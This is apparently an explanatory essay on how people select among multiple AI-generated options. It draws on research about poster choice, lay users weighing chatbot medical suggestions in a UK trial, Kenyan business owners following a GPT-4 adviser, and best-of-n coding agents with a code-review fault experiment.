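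The same check works for a second task, in which people picked the poster that best represented the set. They chose a poster counted as central in 66% of trials when the posters in the set varied and 38% when they were similar. A factor of 0.35 per step gives 66% and 37%.

So the comparison between sets is weak evidence that variety changes what people choose. The 56% is still far above chance, but it has at least two possible causes. People may like moderately busy posters whatever else is shown, or they may avoid the ends of whatever grid they see. The experiment can't separate these explanations because every set had the same centre. A grid running from 0 to +3 could separate them, because favourites would move up to +1 or +2 if the set were influencing the choice.

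Chen and Jiao mention two rival explanations from consumer research. Extremeness aversion is the tendency to avoid the ends of a range. The compromise effect is the extra appeal an option gains from being the middle one. Neumann, Sinha and Böckenholt (2011), in *The Impact of Research Design on the Compromise Effect*, pooled 83 comparisons and found that adding an option raised, on average, the share of choices going to the one that became the middle. They found no sign that the distance between options mattered, which is some evidence against the idea that a wider spread strengthens the effect. But their evidence comes from consumer products, often with a trade-off between price and quality, so it may not carry over to poster styles.

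The pull may also be weaker in real use. *Context effects in consumer decision-making* (Lang, 2026), a review of 460 experimental tests, counts the compromise effect among the best-supported context effects. It also lists studies in which the effect shrank when people paid for their choice, could decline to buy, or knew the product well. Unlike Chen and Jiao's participants, a café owner pays the printer and can reject all eight posters. The size of the grid might also matter. In nine studies with 9,671 people, *Seemingly More Extreme* found that people chose objectively more extreme options from larger sets, because a large set often contains several extremes and each then seems less unusual.

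### When quality is a matter of taste

Picking a central poster is not necessarily a mistake. Chen and Jiao had no measure of quality apart from the choices themselves, whereas Hu and colleagues could ask raters how closely a drawing matched its reference. Without a reference, how good a poster is depends on whom it has to please. The owner's taste is enough if the poster has to please only her, but it is a rough guide to what her customers will like.

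Even professionals often disagree about design. In *TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026), two groups of five designers compared AI-made posters, flyers, logos and similar work, with four designs per request. Their agreement on overall preference was about 0.19, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement. By the paper's measures, the designers agreed about as much as people do about food or films, and less than people do about the quality of photo-style images. They agreed roughly twice as much about typography and spatial accuracy as about colour harmony.

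By a rough estimate from the formula for quality by degree, someone who picks the best of four designs by her own taste gains about one standard deviation for herself. The same pick gains only about 0.2 for another person whose taste correlates with hers at 0.19. Earlier research cited in *Statistical image properties predict aesthetic ratings in abstract paintings* found that people's tastes are much more alike for faces than for abstract art. The owner can therefore probably rely on her own taste more for a photograph of the band than for an abstract pattern.

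Choosing among pictures is harder for AI selectors too. None of the nine ready-made AI judges that Zhu and colleagues tested agreed with the majority of designers more than 55% of the time. In *When the Judge Acts*, Seo (2026) had a small model choose among three or four images for each of 300 requests, such as one for a Chilean family lunch. Human raters had scored how well each image met its request, from 0 to 1. The model's picks averaged 0.770, compared with 0.730 for random picks and 0.929 for the best available, so it achieved about 20% of the possible improvement over random picking. It chose the first image shown about half the time. A larger model chose better and showed almost no preference for the first image, so one AI selector's results are a poor guide to how another will perform.

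Some requests have parts that anyone can check. Roy, Bhatia and Eger (2026), in *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics*, give the example of a request for an animal near a pond with exactly one small branch in the background. A picture of a cockroach that gets the branch right fits this request better than a picture of a cat that gets it wrong. Choosing the cat is a plausible error, because a cat is closer to what people expect in an animal picture. Widely used automatic metrics often scored such typical but wrong pictures higher, while human raters followed the request more closely.

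A non-expert can see flaws in how a picture looks, but can't tell by looking whether the facts it displays are correct. Willison could see the overflowing text on the conservation poster, but had to check its bird counts separately because wrong counts would have looked just as good. The counts were correct.

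## Choosing a diagnosis from a chatbot's suggestions

Someone who asks a chatbot about a bad headache gets a few paragraphs that mention two or three possible conditions, and she has to decide which to take seriously and whether to see a doctor. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of medical advice from language models, cites a poll in which 41% of people who used AI for health information said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider.

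In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) report a randomised trial with 1,298 UK adults that tested how well people use such suggestions. Their data can be used to trace right answers from the model to the conversation and then to the person's decision.

### The trial and its scoring

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios that could arise at home. In one, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema with friends. Each scenario included both relevant and irrelevant details, so that participants had to work out which mattered. Participants played the patient in up to two scenarios. For each, they chose a healthcare service from five options, ranging from self-care to an ambulance, and named all the medical conditions they considered relevant to that choice.

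Three groups each talked to a different language model from 2024: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3, and Cohere's Command R+, which searches the web before answering. A control group used whatever its members would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Each group gave 600 responses between August and October 2024.

A choice of service was correct if it matched the one the three doctors had agreed on. For the conditions, four other doctors read the scenarios without knowing the intended answers and listed the plausible diagnoses. Bean and colleagues combined these lists and, allowing for misspellings, counted a response as correct if it included at least one listed condition, even if its other conditions were wrong. A correct response therefore named something a doctor would consider, which is less demanding than naming the right diagnosis.

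### Where the right answers were lost

When the models received the full text of a scenario, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. In conversation with participants, the same models did so much less often:

| Model | Given the full scenario | In conversation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

Participants' final answers contained a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases. On average, the share of cases with a relevant condition fell by about 26 percentage points from the full scenario to the conversation, and by at least another 34 from the conversation to the final answer.

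The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, which still puts its success rate below 48%. The scoring might have favoured the control group if its members each listed more conditions, but the gap is large, and they were also more likely to name the serious conditions that doctors call red flags.

Users did not necessarily give better answers when their model mentioned relevant conditions more often. Command R+ mentioned them most often in conversation, yet its users named the fewest on average. The differences between models are small enough that chance may explain some of this.

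The models alone recommended the right service in only 56.3% of cases, so even someone who always followed their advice would often have gone to the wrong place. Participants with a chatbot chose correctly in fewer than 44.2% of cases, about the same as the control group. Random guessing would be correct in 20% of cases. All four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

### How well participants chose

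The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were relevant. The odds that a condition was relevant were therefore about 1.2 times as high in participants' lists (0.63) as in the models' suggestions (0.52). Bean and colleagues don't calculate this factor, but it corresponds to participants accepting relevant suggestions about 1.2 times as readily as irrelevant ones.

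The estimate is rough because participants could add conditions of their own, which the calculation treats as if they came from the chatbot. They also didn't have to pick exactly one condition. The researchers used GPT-4o to extract every condition named in the chatbots' replies, so a condition that a chatbot mentioned only to rule it out probably counted as a suggestion.

Another of the trial's results suggests an even lower ratio. The midpoints of the reported ranges suggest that final answers contained an average of about 0.44 relevant conditions. Since answers listed 1.33 conditions on average, about 33% of the listed conditions were relevant, which puts the ratio slightly below 1. The two results may differ because of how conditions were matched or how responses were averaged. By either figure, these participants were poor at selecting relevant conditions.

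Participants would have scored about twice as high by copying out everything the chatbot suggested, because the scoring didn't penalise wrong conditions. They would have done better even by dropping suggestions at random. Someone who kept each suggestion with probability 0.6 would list about 1.33 conditions on average and include a relevant one in at least 41% of cases. Participants did worse than this, which suggests that some of them set the chatbot's suggestions aside and wrote down their own idea.

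Copying out the whole list would not help a real patient much, though, because she would still need to work out which condition is likely and which is dangerous.

A few participants explained how they chose. One said that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Another used a better method, holding back some of the symptoms and later using them to test the conditions the model had suggested. This check needs no medical training, and a match is evidence for a suggestion because the withheld symptoms could have contradicted it.

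Doctors don't always use a model's suggestions well either. Bean and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors with a language model did only slightly better at diagnosis than doctors without one, and both groups did worse than the model alone.

### Missing symptoms

The models named relevant conditions less often in conversation, and participants' poor choices don't explain that. To look for a cause, the researchers read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information. In seven of those 16, the participant mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked.

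In one conversation about gallstones, the participant left out where the pain was, how bad it was and how often it came, so Command R+ lacked the details that pointed to gallstones. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) reported that about half of the mistakes appeared to come from user error. The nearest figure in the paper is the 16 of 30 conversations that began with an incomplete message, whether or not they ended in a mistake. "User error" is also a harsh description, because patients often don't know which symptoms matter and rely on doctors to ask.

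In two transcripts about a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, participants told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. The model advised one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Bean and colleagues present this as inconsistency in the model, but they also note that only the participant told to seek emergency care had said the headache came on suddenly. Sudden onset is a warning sign of such a bleed, so the missing detail may explain part of the difference. Lying down was still bad advice, because the symptoms both participants described can also mean meningitis.

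Giving the model more information did not always help. In two of the 30 conversations, the model first gave correct suggestions, then added wrong ones after the participant supplied further details. In two others, its response focused on a minor term in the participant's message, such as "Saudi Arabia".

*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from Google researchers, attributes the trial's drop in performance largely to incomplete or misrepresented information from non-experts. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025), also a later paper from Google researchers, gives a similar explanation. The figures don't support this, because more than half of the drop came after the model had already named a relevant condition. Missing details could have contributed to that part of the drop too, since a model that knows little about the patient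 may list the right condition among several others. But better questions from the chatbot would not by themselves teach people how to choose among its answers.

### Benchmarks and simulated patients

Bean and colleagues also tried two tests on the same models that did not require recruiting 1,298 people, but neither would have given a developer adequate warning of these problems.

The researchers tested the models on 236 questions from MedQA, a widely used set of medical licensing exam questions, choosing ones about conditions relevant to their scenarios. The models usually scored above 60%, roughly the pass mark for a human candidate. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions for a scenario, but fewer than 20% of the participants using that model got the scenario right. An exam question supplies the relevant facts and a short list of answers, so it doesn't test what a patient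 would think to mention or what she would do with the reply.

The other test replaced the participants with GPT-4o, which played a patient with no medical knowledge, talked to each of the three models and then answered the same two questions. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of 300 conversations, far more often than real people did. Their answers also varied much less. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right service or all ten chose the wrong one.

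Simulated patients could still be useful if they did well and badly on the same scenarios as people. For the choice of service, the relationship was weak, with the human success rate 2 to 3 points higher when the simulated rate was 10 points higher. For naming conditions, none of the three models showed a detectable relationship. With only ten scenarios per model, the estimates are imprecise and a modest link may exist, but they rule out anything close to a one-to-one match.

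Testing a generate-and-select pipeline with a program in place of the person may not show how well people would choose. The simulated patient was a language model that had read the whole scenario and was judging text from language models, so it probably left out less than a person would and could use the replies more easily. A newer model might imitate patients better, but its developers would have to compare it with real people to know.

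### What newer systems change

The three models in the trial are now more than two years old, so their success rates are out of date. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but were unsure whether the people using them would benefit. Better suggestions would make selection less important. If 80% of a newer model's suggestions were relevant and a person's acceptance ratio remained 1.2, a person who chose only from those suggestions would be right about 83% of the time.

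Newer products do not reliably judge urgency at that level. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* examined a consumer health tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026, using 60 cases written by clinicians. The tool recognised classic emergencies such as stroke, but underestimated the urgency of 52% of emergencies. For diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, it advised an evaluation within 24 to 48 hours. According to *CARE-Bench*, it also recommended too much care in 64.8% of cases that people could have managed at home. No patients took part, so the test measured the tool's advice and not what people would do with it.

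A single reply can also contain several pieces of advice. *CARE-Bench* gives the example of an answer about dizziness that includes self-care tips, signs that call for urgent care and a request for more information. The reader has to choose which part applies to her, even though the answer doesn't look like a set of options.

#### Chatbots that ask questions

There is good evidence that a chatbot can learn about some of the missing symptoms by asking questions. Breda and colleagues randomly assigned 13,917 users of the Fitbit app to one of five chatbots, all built on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. One let the user guide the conversation, and the others asked follow-up questions before giving a final list of possible diagnoses. These four were on average 27.6% more accurate than the first. It made no clear difference whether they used the standard questions doctors learn or chose their own.

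Accuracy here means that one of the top five diagnoses on the chatbot's list matched the diagnosis the user later reported getting from a clinician. The interviews therefore raised coverage, in generate-and-select terms. The study didn't measure which of the five diagnoses users believed, or whether they sought the right care. It could score only users who saw a clinician and reported the result, which leaves out people who stayed home because the chatbot wrongly reassured them.

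People also like chatbots to ask them questions. Sayres and colleagues trained a chatbot to seek out missing details, then had 130 people discuss a health question of their own with it and with another chatbot. Participants rated the trained chatbot as more helpful and better tailored to their situation. But satisfaction is weak evidence of better decisions. In the UK trial, people who had used GPT-4o were more willing than the control group to recommend language models for medical purposes, even though they had done worse at naming relevant conditions.

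#### Ranked suggestions

Showing how likely each condition is might help people choose. Ada, a symptom checker that predates chatbots like ChatGPT, ranks its suggestions and gives a frequency for each. *Technology-supported self-triage decision making* (Kopka, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared Ada with ChatGPT in a randomised trial with 600 people in Germany. Participants read a real patient's description of symptoms and chose between emergency care, a doctor's appointment and self-care. They then saw a page of advice from one of the two systems and chose again.

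With Ada's advice, the share of correct choices rose from 53.2% to 64.5%, while with ChatGPT's it stayed at about 54%. Most of Ada's benefit came from cases that needed only self-care, where correct choices rose from 13.1% to 36.9%. ChatGPT's advice made people more cautious, and correct choices in self-care cases fell from 16.3% to 8.1%.

The researchers had entered the symptoms themselves, so participants could not cause a failure by leaving one out. The trial therefore comes closer than the UK one to isolating how people use advice. It still can't show that ranking helps, because the two systems also gave different advice, and Ada's may have been better. The data come from March 2024, which is earlier than the publication date suggests.

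Interviews with another 24 people offer some support for ranking diagnoses. One participant noticed that Ada gave a fracture a frequency of only 4 in 100 and chose the most likely condition instead. Others saw several very different diagnoses, felt unable to choose and decided to see a doctor quickly. That is reasonable for someone who knows she can't judge the diagnoses, but it is costly if thousands of people with minor complaints do the same.

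Kopka and colleagues also report how often participants followed right and wrong advice. This would give both of a selector's error rates, but the counts are inconsistent. They include 170 people who started with a wrong choice and then saw correct advice from Ada, but only about 141 of the 301 people in the Ada group started with a wrong choice.

#### A direct test with newer models

A Chinese trial comes closest to repeating the UK experiment with newer models. Its registry entry, reproduced by the clinical-trials site Syfrah (2025), describes 6,360 participants who each read one of 48 short cases. They listed up to three diagnoses in order of likelihood, consulted either a search engine or one of two DeepSeek models, then revised their list. The researchers recorded both lists, so they can tell whether the model supplied a diagnosis that participants had missed or led them to rank the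 right one first.

The trial finished in July 2025, but the entry gives no results. The researchers excluded people in the search group who finished in under three minutes and people in the DeepSeek group who finished in under six. If people who hurry also choose badly, the stricter limit would make the DeepSeek group look better than it was.

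## Choosing business advice in Kenya

People in the UK medical trial made decisions about fictional illnesses, but Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) studied decisions about real businesses in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*. They gave small-business owners in Kenya an AI adviser and tracked their revenue and profit. Owners whose businesses had been doing badly did worse with the adviser, while owners who had been doing well may have done better. The researchers attribute this difference mainly to which suggestions the owners followed.

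### The experiment

The researchers recruited 640 owners through a Facebook advertisement in 2023. The median owner was 26 and had run the business for a year. After three surveys of revenue and profit, they grouped owners by gender and earlier performance and randomised within each group. This method, called stratified randomisation, makes the two arms of an experiment similar on those characteristics.

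In one arm, 322 owners could message an adviser on WhatsApp running on OpenAI's GPT-4. It answered each business question with three to five numbered suggestions, and owners could type a number to learn more about that suggestion. The other 318 owners received links to business guides from the International Labour Organization (ILO), a UN agency. The guides served as a placebo, and only one owner later mentioned them when describing changes to the business.

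Owners who used the adviser received a median of 15 suggestions, and heavy users raised the average to nearly two dozen. The researchers had warned owners that some advice might be wrong and encouraged them to think carefully about what to follow. Owners could act on several suggestions or on none.

The main outcome was an index of weekly and monthly revenue and profit, which owners reported in four surveys over about two months. Before those surveys, the researchers registered a plan to compare owners above and below the median for earlier performance, so they did not try many splits and report the one that worked. They also planned comparisons by gender and by earlier ChatGPT use, but found no detectable difference in either.

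### Who gained and who lost

The adviser had no detectable effect on average, but the two halves of the sample moved in opposite directions:

| Owners | Effect (standard deviations) | 95% interval | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.05 | −0.06 to 0.16 | 0.32 |
| Below the median | −0.09 | −0.15 to −0.03 | 0.02 |
| Above the median | 0.19 | −0.02 to 0.38 | 0.09 |
| Difference between halves | 0.27 | 0.06 to 0.48 | 0.02 |

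The effects and intervals come from two 2024 drafts. The p-values come from the appendix to the final version, where Otis and colleagues corrected them for testing several results at once. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the adviser had no effect.

The final version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, appeared in *Management Science*. It reports a difference of just over 0.20 standard deviations, a loss of nearly 10% for weaker performers, and a possible gain of over 15% for stronger ones. In the 2024 drafts, the effects in the table correspond to a loss of about 8% and a gain of about 15%. On that scale, the interval for weaker performers runs from a 3% loss to a 13% loss, while the interval for stronger performers runs from a 2% loss to a 30% gain, so the harm is better established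 than the benefit.

The result also depends somewhat on the measure of performance. The registered plan included versions of the index on a roughly logarithmic scale, and these gave the weakest results. Otis and colleagues prefer the versions in plain Kenyan shillings because the other scale is very sensitive to the choice of units and to businesses that report zero. Those are good reasons, but a sceptic could fairly give the split a little less weight.

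### The argument that selection explains the split

In earlier experiments on narrow tasks, such as answering customers' messages, weaker workers usually gained the most from AI. The researchers suggest in *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East) that one reason is that people can often use the output for a narrow task with little change, whereas a business owner has to decide which advice fits her situation.

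They reach this explanation partly by ruling out others. Weaker performers who used the adviser sent a median of nine messages, and stronger performers sent eight. Both groups received a median of 15 suggestions, on similar topics. Programs trained on the text of either the questions or the answers could not predict which group an owner belonged to.

Both groups also seem to have acted on the advice. Words from the adviser's answers were more likely to appear in owners' later descriptions of how they had changed their businesses, even after Otis and colleagues accounted for the words in the owners' own questions.

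But the two groups described different changes. Among weaker performers, 41% of those without the adviser mentioned discounts or advertising, and the adviser raised that share by about 12 percentage points. It had no detectable effect on that share among stronger performers, who more often described changes specific to their businesses. One began renting out gaming accessories in a cybercafé, and another found a way to get power during blackouts. Stronger performers with the adviser also used about 20% more uncommon words, such as "headphones" and "peanut", than those without it.

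A modest difference in judgement could produce opposite results from the same advice. Suppose 40% of suggestions are good for a given business, and following a good one gains as much as following a bad one loses. If an owner is 1.2 times as likely to accept a good suggestion as a bad one, 44% of the advice she follows is good, so on average she loses money and would do better without an adviser. If another owner is twice as likely to accept a good suggestion as a bad one, 57% of the advice she follows is good, and on average she gains.

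These numbers are invented because the experiment doesn't provide the data needed to calculate τ and f for either group. The researchers know what the adviser suggested and roughly what owners did, but not which suggestions were right for which business. Their diagram of good and bad advice is only an illustration.

### Why generic advice is a plausible error

Cutting prices is a good example of advice that can be sound for one business and ruinous for another. Let m be a shop's margin, the share of the price left after paying for the goods, and let d be the size of the price cut as a share of the old price. To earn the same gross profit as before, the shop must increase the quantity it sells by

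d/(m − d).

A shop with a 60% margin recovers the cost of a 10% price cut if sales rise by 20%, but a shop with a 20% margin has to double its sales. A shop with a thin margin also needs many more extra sales to cover the cost of an advertisement.

A milk seller in the experiment, one of the weaker performers, asked how to keep customers after a supplier's price rise forced the shop to raise its own prices. The adviser suggested flexible pricing, among other things. When the seller asked for more detail, the adviser proposed a free litre for anyone who bought ten, which cuts the price per litre by 9%, and occasional "buy one get one free" offers, which halve it. It did not ask what the seller paid for the milk or how much profit each litre made.

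Special offers and advertising are generally reasonable ideas. Otis and colleagues include both among the 16 business practices they use to measure how well owners manage. The advice is attractive because an owner has probably seen other shops do the same, and a discount is easy to understand and needs no money up front. But these reasons don't show whether the advice suits her business.

This makes generic advice harder to catch than a factual error. Anyone who knows the date of an event can see that a poster has it wrong, but the suggestion to offer a discount contains no false statement to spot. The owner can find the problem only in her own accounts, and she may miss it there too if she doesn't keep track of costs.

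### Weak points in the argument

Generic advice may explain some of the losses, but the figures on discounts and advertising fit that explanation less well than they first appear to. Without the adviser, 55% of stronger performers and 41% of weaker ones mentioned discounts or advertising. With it, roughly 50% of stronger performers and 53% of weaker ones did. So the adviser brought weaker performers close to what successful owners were already doing. This could still have harmed them if discounts suited their businesses less well, but a keyword count can't show that.

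The increase also looks too small to account for the whole loss. If the adviser harmed only the extra 12% of weaker performers who turned to discounts or advertising, each of them would have had to lose about 80% of revenue and profit to bring the group's average down by nearly 10%. Other changes probably contributed, although the 12% and 10% figures are uncertain and owners who would have offered discounts anyway may have cut prices further.

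The two groups also responded somewhat differently to the adviser. In the final version's appendix, if a word appeared in the advice, the chance that a stronger performer used it when describing changes rose by 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for a weaker performer. Stronger performers also credited the adviser much more often, with access raising the share who mentioned the AI by 10 percentage points, compared with about 2 among weaker performers. Stronger performers may have chosen better advice, but they may also have used more of it.

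The text analysis was exploratory because the researchers looked for an explanation after they had seen the split. They had proposed seven other possible mechanisms in their registered plan, including management practices, time management and innovation, but the surveys showed no consistent pattern in any of them. Otis and colleagues suggest that tailored advice may help different owners in different ways, which would be hard to detect with fixed survey questions. That is possible, but it makes the explanation harder to test.

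#### Money and skill

An owner may recognise the best suggestion but be unable to afford it. Selling gas cylinders requires buying some first, while a discount costs nothing until a customer buys something. If weaker performers have less cash, they might choose discounts for that reason, even if they know which idea is best. Otis and colleagues say they don't know whether weaker performers could learn to choose better or whether the losses reflect deeper differences in skill.

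The milk seller's later messages illustrate the difficulty. The seller followed advice specific to the business and added other dairy products, but couldn't find a reliable supplier, customers didn't like them, and the yoghurt failed. The idea may have been wrong, or the seller may have lacked the contacts to carry out a good one.

By contrast, a stronger performer who ran a fast-food stall beside a minibus terminus responded to the first suggestions by objecting that a more distinctive menu would push prices beyond what local customers could pay. The owner later asked how to test new ideas without damaging the business. This looks like the judgement the researchers have in mind. But these are two conversations out of hundreds, and knowing your customers helps with carrying out an idea as well as choosing it.

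### An earlier explanation

In a February 2024 draft, Otis and colleagues explained the same split differently. They argued that weaker performers did worse because they asked about harder problems, such as falling demand or a competitor's price cuts. Stronger performers more often asked how to expand. Perhaps no adviser can rescue a failing shop, and trying can cost money.

To measure difficulty, the researchers compared each question with two invented ones, one from a business in deep trouble and one from a business with few problems. Weaker performers' questions were 0.22 standard deviations closer to the troubled business's question, with an interval from −0.04 to 0.47. The researchers acknowledged in the draft that this was weak evidence.

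By the middle of 2024, the researchers had dropped this explanation. They had added the analysis of what owners changed and now concluded that the two groups asked similar questions. But the new tests could easily have missed the earlier difference. If two equally large groups differ by 0.22 standard deviations on some measure, the best possible cut-off assigns only about 54% of people to the right group. The program used to identify the groups from their questions was right 49% of the time, with an interval from 42% to 58%. That interval includes 54%, so weaker performers may still have asked somewhat harder questions.

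Later versions are more cautious. The difference between the halves fell from 0.27 standard deviations to "nearly 0.25" in a later preprint of *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* and just over 0.20 in the journal. Stronger performers "benefited" in the 2024 drafts but "may have benefited" in the journal. The researchers' article for managers in *MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East*, however, presents both the 15% gain and the role of judgement as established.

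### How to separate the explanations

In a better test, experienced advisers with access to each business's accounts would rate every suggestion before the owner acts on it. Comparing these ratings with what owners did would give estimates of τ and f. If weaker and stronger performers had the same acceptance ratio, selection could not explain the split.

The researchers could then randomly assign weaker performers to different groups. One group would choose alone, and a second would receive an experienced adviser's pick from the same list. If poor selection causes the losses, the pick should prevent them. A third group would choose alone but receive practical help carrying out the choice, and a fourth would receive money. Money can raise profits by itself, so a fifth group should receive money without the AI. To test the February explanation, the researchers could restrict some owners' advisers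 to routine matters such as stock records and see whether the losses shrank.

Such an experiment would need many more than 640 owners, since that number left the size of the original split very uncertain. GiveDirectly's *What 21,000 WhatsApp messages reveal about AI utility in extreme poverty contexts* describes a pilot in Rwanda that offered 832 people both a chatbot and cash transfers of about $1,000. Because they were offered both, the pilot can't show whether money makes advice more useful.

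### Training owners or narrowing the options

In MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, the researchers propose giving the AI more information about each business, adding checklists and warnings about tactics that destroy margins, and referring important decisions to a person. The Kenya experiment tested none of these. David Holtz, one of the researchers, told Columbia Business School there is some evidence that human coaches can help. Klinger (2024), in *Kenya AI Mentor (Otis et al) Revised*, also mentions unpublished work by Otis in which a differently designed adviser produced quite different results, but gives no figures.

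Several trials registered in 2025 and 2026 are relevant to these ideas, but their registry entries contain no results yet. In Chile, *AI Training for Micro-Entrepreneurs* (Balmaceda and Ronconi, 2025) tests a short course that teaches owners to prompt AI, keep records and plan their finances. Knowing her margins could help an owner reject a bad discount. In Tanzania, *The Effects of Voice-Based Digital Training and Generative AI on the Self-Employed* (Bhattacharya, Roessler and Tibanywana, 2026) compares people assigned to training, a voice-based AI assistant, both or neither. This comparison can show whether training makes AI advice more useful, although the planned outcomes concern credit, financial literacy and business skills more than profit.

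Alternatively, the assistant could narrow the options. Educate!, an organisation that trains young entrepreneurs, began developing an AI coach in 2025 that records a user's daily sales and expenses, calculates profit and flags missing costs before suggesting immediate next steps. Human advisers are available when needed. An assistant with these figures could calculate that a discount would leave no profit, but the Kenyan adviser could do so only if the owner supplied the figures.

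A trial in Indonesia may show whether better records help. *The impact of an AI platform advisor on informal firms in Indonesia* (Cirera and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan to give each of 600 businesses an AI assistant, business-management software, both or neither. The final surveys are planned for 2027.

The closest replication is *Testing an LLM-Based Intervention Tool in Uganda* (Anderson, 2026), a registered trial of a customised AI mentor with 332 business owners, half of them in a control group. It measures sales and profits and runs until the end of 2027. The trial has about half as many owners as the Kenyan experiment, so if incomes vary as much, its intervals would be about 1.4 times as wide. Even if it found the original difference of 0.27 standard deviations, the interval would just include zero, so a null result would be weak evidence about whether the Kenyan split was real.

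The ILO has built a WhatsApp adviser from its business-training materials. *Africa's Informal Businesses Need an AI Dividend They Can Count* (Tsipursky, 2026) reports that 838 entrepreneurs had used it by July 2026 and exchanged more than 64,000 messages, but notes that these figures don't show whether anyone earned more.

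## Choosing among solutions from coding agents

A computer can test a program in seconds, whereas a business owner in Kenya could find out whether a discount worked only by offering it. Coding agents, which are AI systems that edit a project's files and run commands, often run such tests themselves. Two of them, OpenAI's Codex and Cursor, also let a user request several solutions to one task and keep one. The user's choice matters most for faults that the tests don't catch, which are hard to find by reading the code.

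### What Codex and Cursor leave to the user

*ChatGPT Codex now offers multiple code options per task* (Gülen, 2025) reported in June 2025 that Codex could generate several responses to one task for the user to choose from. The forum post *Codex generates multiple responses simultaneously* quotes OpenAI's announcement, which offered the feature to paying subscribers. According to OpenAI's *Command line options*, a user who submits a task from a terminal gets one attempt by default and can request up to four.

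OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025) describes an agent that works on a task for between one and 30 minutes in an isolated copy of the project. The agent can run the project's tests, which compare the code's results with expected ones, and tools that check for style problems and common mistakes. The user then sees the changed lines with a summary, the logs and the test results. She can accept the changes, ask for revisions or open a pull request, a proposal that the project's maintainers review before merging. OpenAI told users that reviewing all the code by hand was still essential.

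Version 2.0 of Cursor, a code editor with built-in agents, let up to eight agents work on one prompt, according to its release notes, *New Coding Model and Agent Interface*. In December 2025, Cursor added a judge, another AI agent that recommended one of the finished solutions and explained why. A Cursor employee said the judge examined each solution's logic and explored the project to confirm that the solution was correct, but didn't optimise for code size, style, design or cost.

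Version 3, from April 2026, replaced this with the command /best-of-n, which sends one task to several models, each working in its own copy of the project. According to Cursor's announcement, a parent agent comments on the results, and the user picks one or asks the agent to merge parts of several. Cursor's manual page *Worktrees* adds that the command only compares the solutions, so the user still has to apply the chosen one. The agents can build and test the project in their copies, but the manual describes no test that every candidate must pass.

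Tests are less useful for choosing among candidates that have all passed them. OpenAI trained the first Codex model to keep running tests until they passed. If all four attempts pass, any remaining faults are ones the tests missed, and the user has to choose on other grounds.

OpenAI recommends merging parts of several solutions for complicated tasks, and Cursor's parent agent can do this on request. But the test results for the separate solutions don't apply to the merged program, because parts that each work in their original program can fail together.

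Some users find comparing versions too much work. In a Cursor forum thread, *What's the point of multiple agents?*, one user found it difficult to read and compare the code of each version and wanted to try the finished versions instead. Another pointed out that each extra agent adds a whole review, and preferred to spend that time improving the request. The same user did find several agents useful when looking for bugs in existing code, because each one followed a different path. People who post in such threads may be unusually dissatisfied, but four attempts do take about four times as long to read as one.

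### Why faults in code are hard to see

Suppose the café owner wants a program for her loyalty scheme. Customers at level 1 get no discount, those at levels 2 to 4 get 10%, and those at level 5 or above get 25%. One version gives the 10% discount to customers whose level is greater than 2 and less than 5. It works for everyone except customers at level 2, who pay full price.

*First Come First Served* (Fregnan, Braz and colleagues, 2022) used this fault in an experiment on code review. Correcting it means changing "greater than 2" to "2 or more", which adds a single character to the code. The faulty program runs without an error message and looks the same on screen as a correct one.

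The owner could find the fault without reading any code, because she knows what a customer at level 2 should pay. But she has to try a customer at level 2. If one customer in 20 is at that level and she tries ten customers at random, she has a 60% chance of missing the fault. Tests have the same weakness, since they check only the cases someone thought to include.

Comparing versions doesn't necessarily help. Two correct programs can use different names, divide the work differently and store data in different places, so a tool that highlights every difference will mostly highlight harmless ones. A reviewer can consider each difference in a 15-line change, but a missing character is much easier to overlook in a 500-line change.

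Experienced programmers can narrow the search by reading the code. *Vibe coding* (2025) describes how they scan AI-written code and sense whether its structure suits the task. They also check it against the rest of the project, for example by opening another file to see whether a name or path matches. As they read, they note the main names and decisions so that they can judge the next change faster. This last habit is probably less useful when they are choosing among several attempts, because much of what they learn about a rejected version no longer applies. Someone who can't read code can do none of this and has to judge the program by trying it.

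### How often reviewers miss a fault

In the experiment by Fregnan and colleagues, 106 people, including 72 software developers, reviewed a code change consisting of five short Java files. The participants did not know that the researchers had put one fault in the first file and another in the last. One was the loyalty-discount fault, and the other was a missing "break" instruction that doubled the shipping cost for the UK. The researchers randomly chose which fault came first.

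| Fault | Found when in the first file | Found when in the last file |
|---|---|---|
| Discount | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Missing "break" | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

The difference for the discount fault is unlikely to be due to chance, but the smaller difference for the missing "break" could be. Participants had the first file on screen for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1, so fading attention is a plausible explanation. The paper reports 64% lower odds of finding the discount fault, which corresponds to a drop in probability from 61% to 36%, a relative decrease of about 41%.

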